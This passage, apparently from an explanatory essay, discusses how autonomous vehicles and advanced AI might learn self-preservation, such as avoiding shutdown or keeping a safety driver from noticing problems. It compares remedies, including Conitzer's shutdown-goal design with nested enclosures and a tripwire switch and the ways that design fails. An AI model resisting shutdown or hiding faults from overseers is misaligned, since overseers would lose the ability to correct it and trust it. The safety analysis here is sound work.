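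Training could blur this distinction. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) mentions game-playing agents rewarded for finding new things. They learned to avoid dying even when death only sent them back to the start, because the start had become too familiar. A driving system might similarly learn to avoid takeovers if its reward stopped whenever a safety driver took over. Driving well is usually the easiest way to do this, but training would also favour behaviour that kept the safety driver from noticing a problem.

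The argument applies more strongly to software that plans over days and can affect its own operation, such as an agent that runs a fleet and schedules its own updates and repairs. Developers could reduce the risk by giving this software no control over the brakes or its own off switch.

### Keeping self-protection in its place

The most direct remedy is to rank self-protection below people's safety and human commands. Isaac Asimov's fictional Third Law of Robotics does this, and the designers of Auto GCAS similarly put doing no harm and not interfering ahead of preventing crashes. Fisher doubts that such a law would keep constraining a very intelligent machine, because errors could disable the law's conditions or the machine could reason its way around them.

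Fisher prefers a weighted sum of harm to people, harm to society and harm to the machine's mind, and would allow any action that doesn't make the total worse. This leaves the machine free to pursue its own work when nobody is affected. But in an emergency every option may make the total worse, as the river and the street both do, so the rule also needs a way to choose the least bad one. Someone must also set the weights, and if injuries count for too little, the machine will choose the street again.

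Another remedy is to limit the period over which a machine protects itself. Fisher suggests giving machines a strong sense of "temporariness", so that they give little weight to whether they are switched off now or later. In a vehicle, engineers could do this by counting damage only over the current flight or the next few seconds, so that the software gains nothing by preventing a later shutdown. However, a drone that looks only a few seconds ahead would not detect that its battery won't last the journey home, so it would still need fixed rules for dangers that develop slowly.

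Conitzer makes shutdown the machine's main goal and useful work a secondary goal, for when it can't switch itself off. The machine runs inside two nested enclosures, with an off switch between them. Developers make the inner enclosure just weak enough that any dangerous ability would let the machine out to the switch. For example, they might set up a website that switches the machine off when it visits, so that if it ever gained free access to the internet, it would shut itself down. A machine without such abilities can't reach the switch, so it does its work.

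Conitzer lists many ways this could fail. The machine might do damage while trying to switch itself off, or delay shutdown until it had finished its other task. It might try to help similar machines shut down first. People might strengthen the inner enclosure after each shutdown until it no longer protected them. They might also come to depend on a machine that one day finds the switch.

The table applies each remedy to the failing drone and to the termination order.

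| Remedy | River or street | Order to terminate the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Self-protection ranks below people and commands | River | Obeys |
| Self-protection counts only during the current flight | Street | Refuses |
| Shutdown is the main goal | Whichever ends the flight sooner | Obeys |

Only the ranking gets both cases right, because no other remedy takes the people on the ground into account. A time limit can stop a machine from resisting its next update, but it doesn't help in an emergency that begins and ends within one flight. Shutdown goals are even less suitable for a vehicle in motion. A drone whose top goal was to switch off might stop its motors in the air if it could, as two Amazon drones did by mistake. Conitzer intends shutdown goals for much more capable AI, which people worry nobody will be able to switch off.

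For a vehicle, the ranking should come first, and engineers can make it hard to bypass by building the termination command into a separate circuit that the planner can't block. The circuit has to check who sent the command, because otherwise a stranger could bring down a drone over a crowd.
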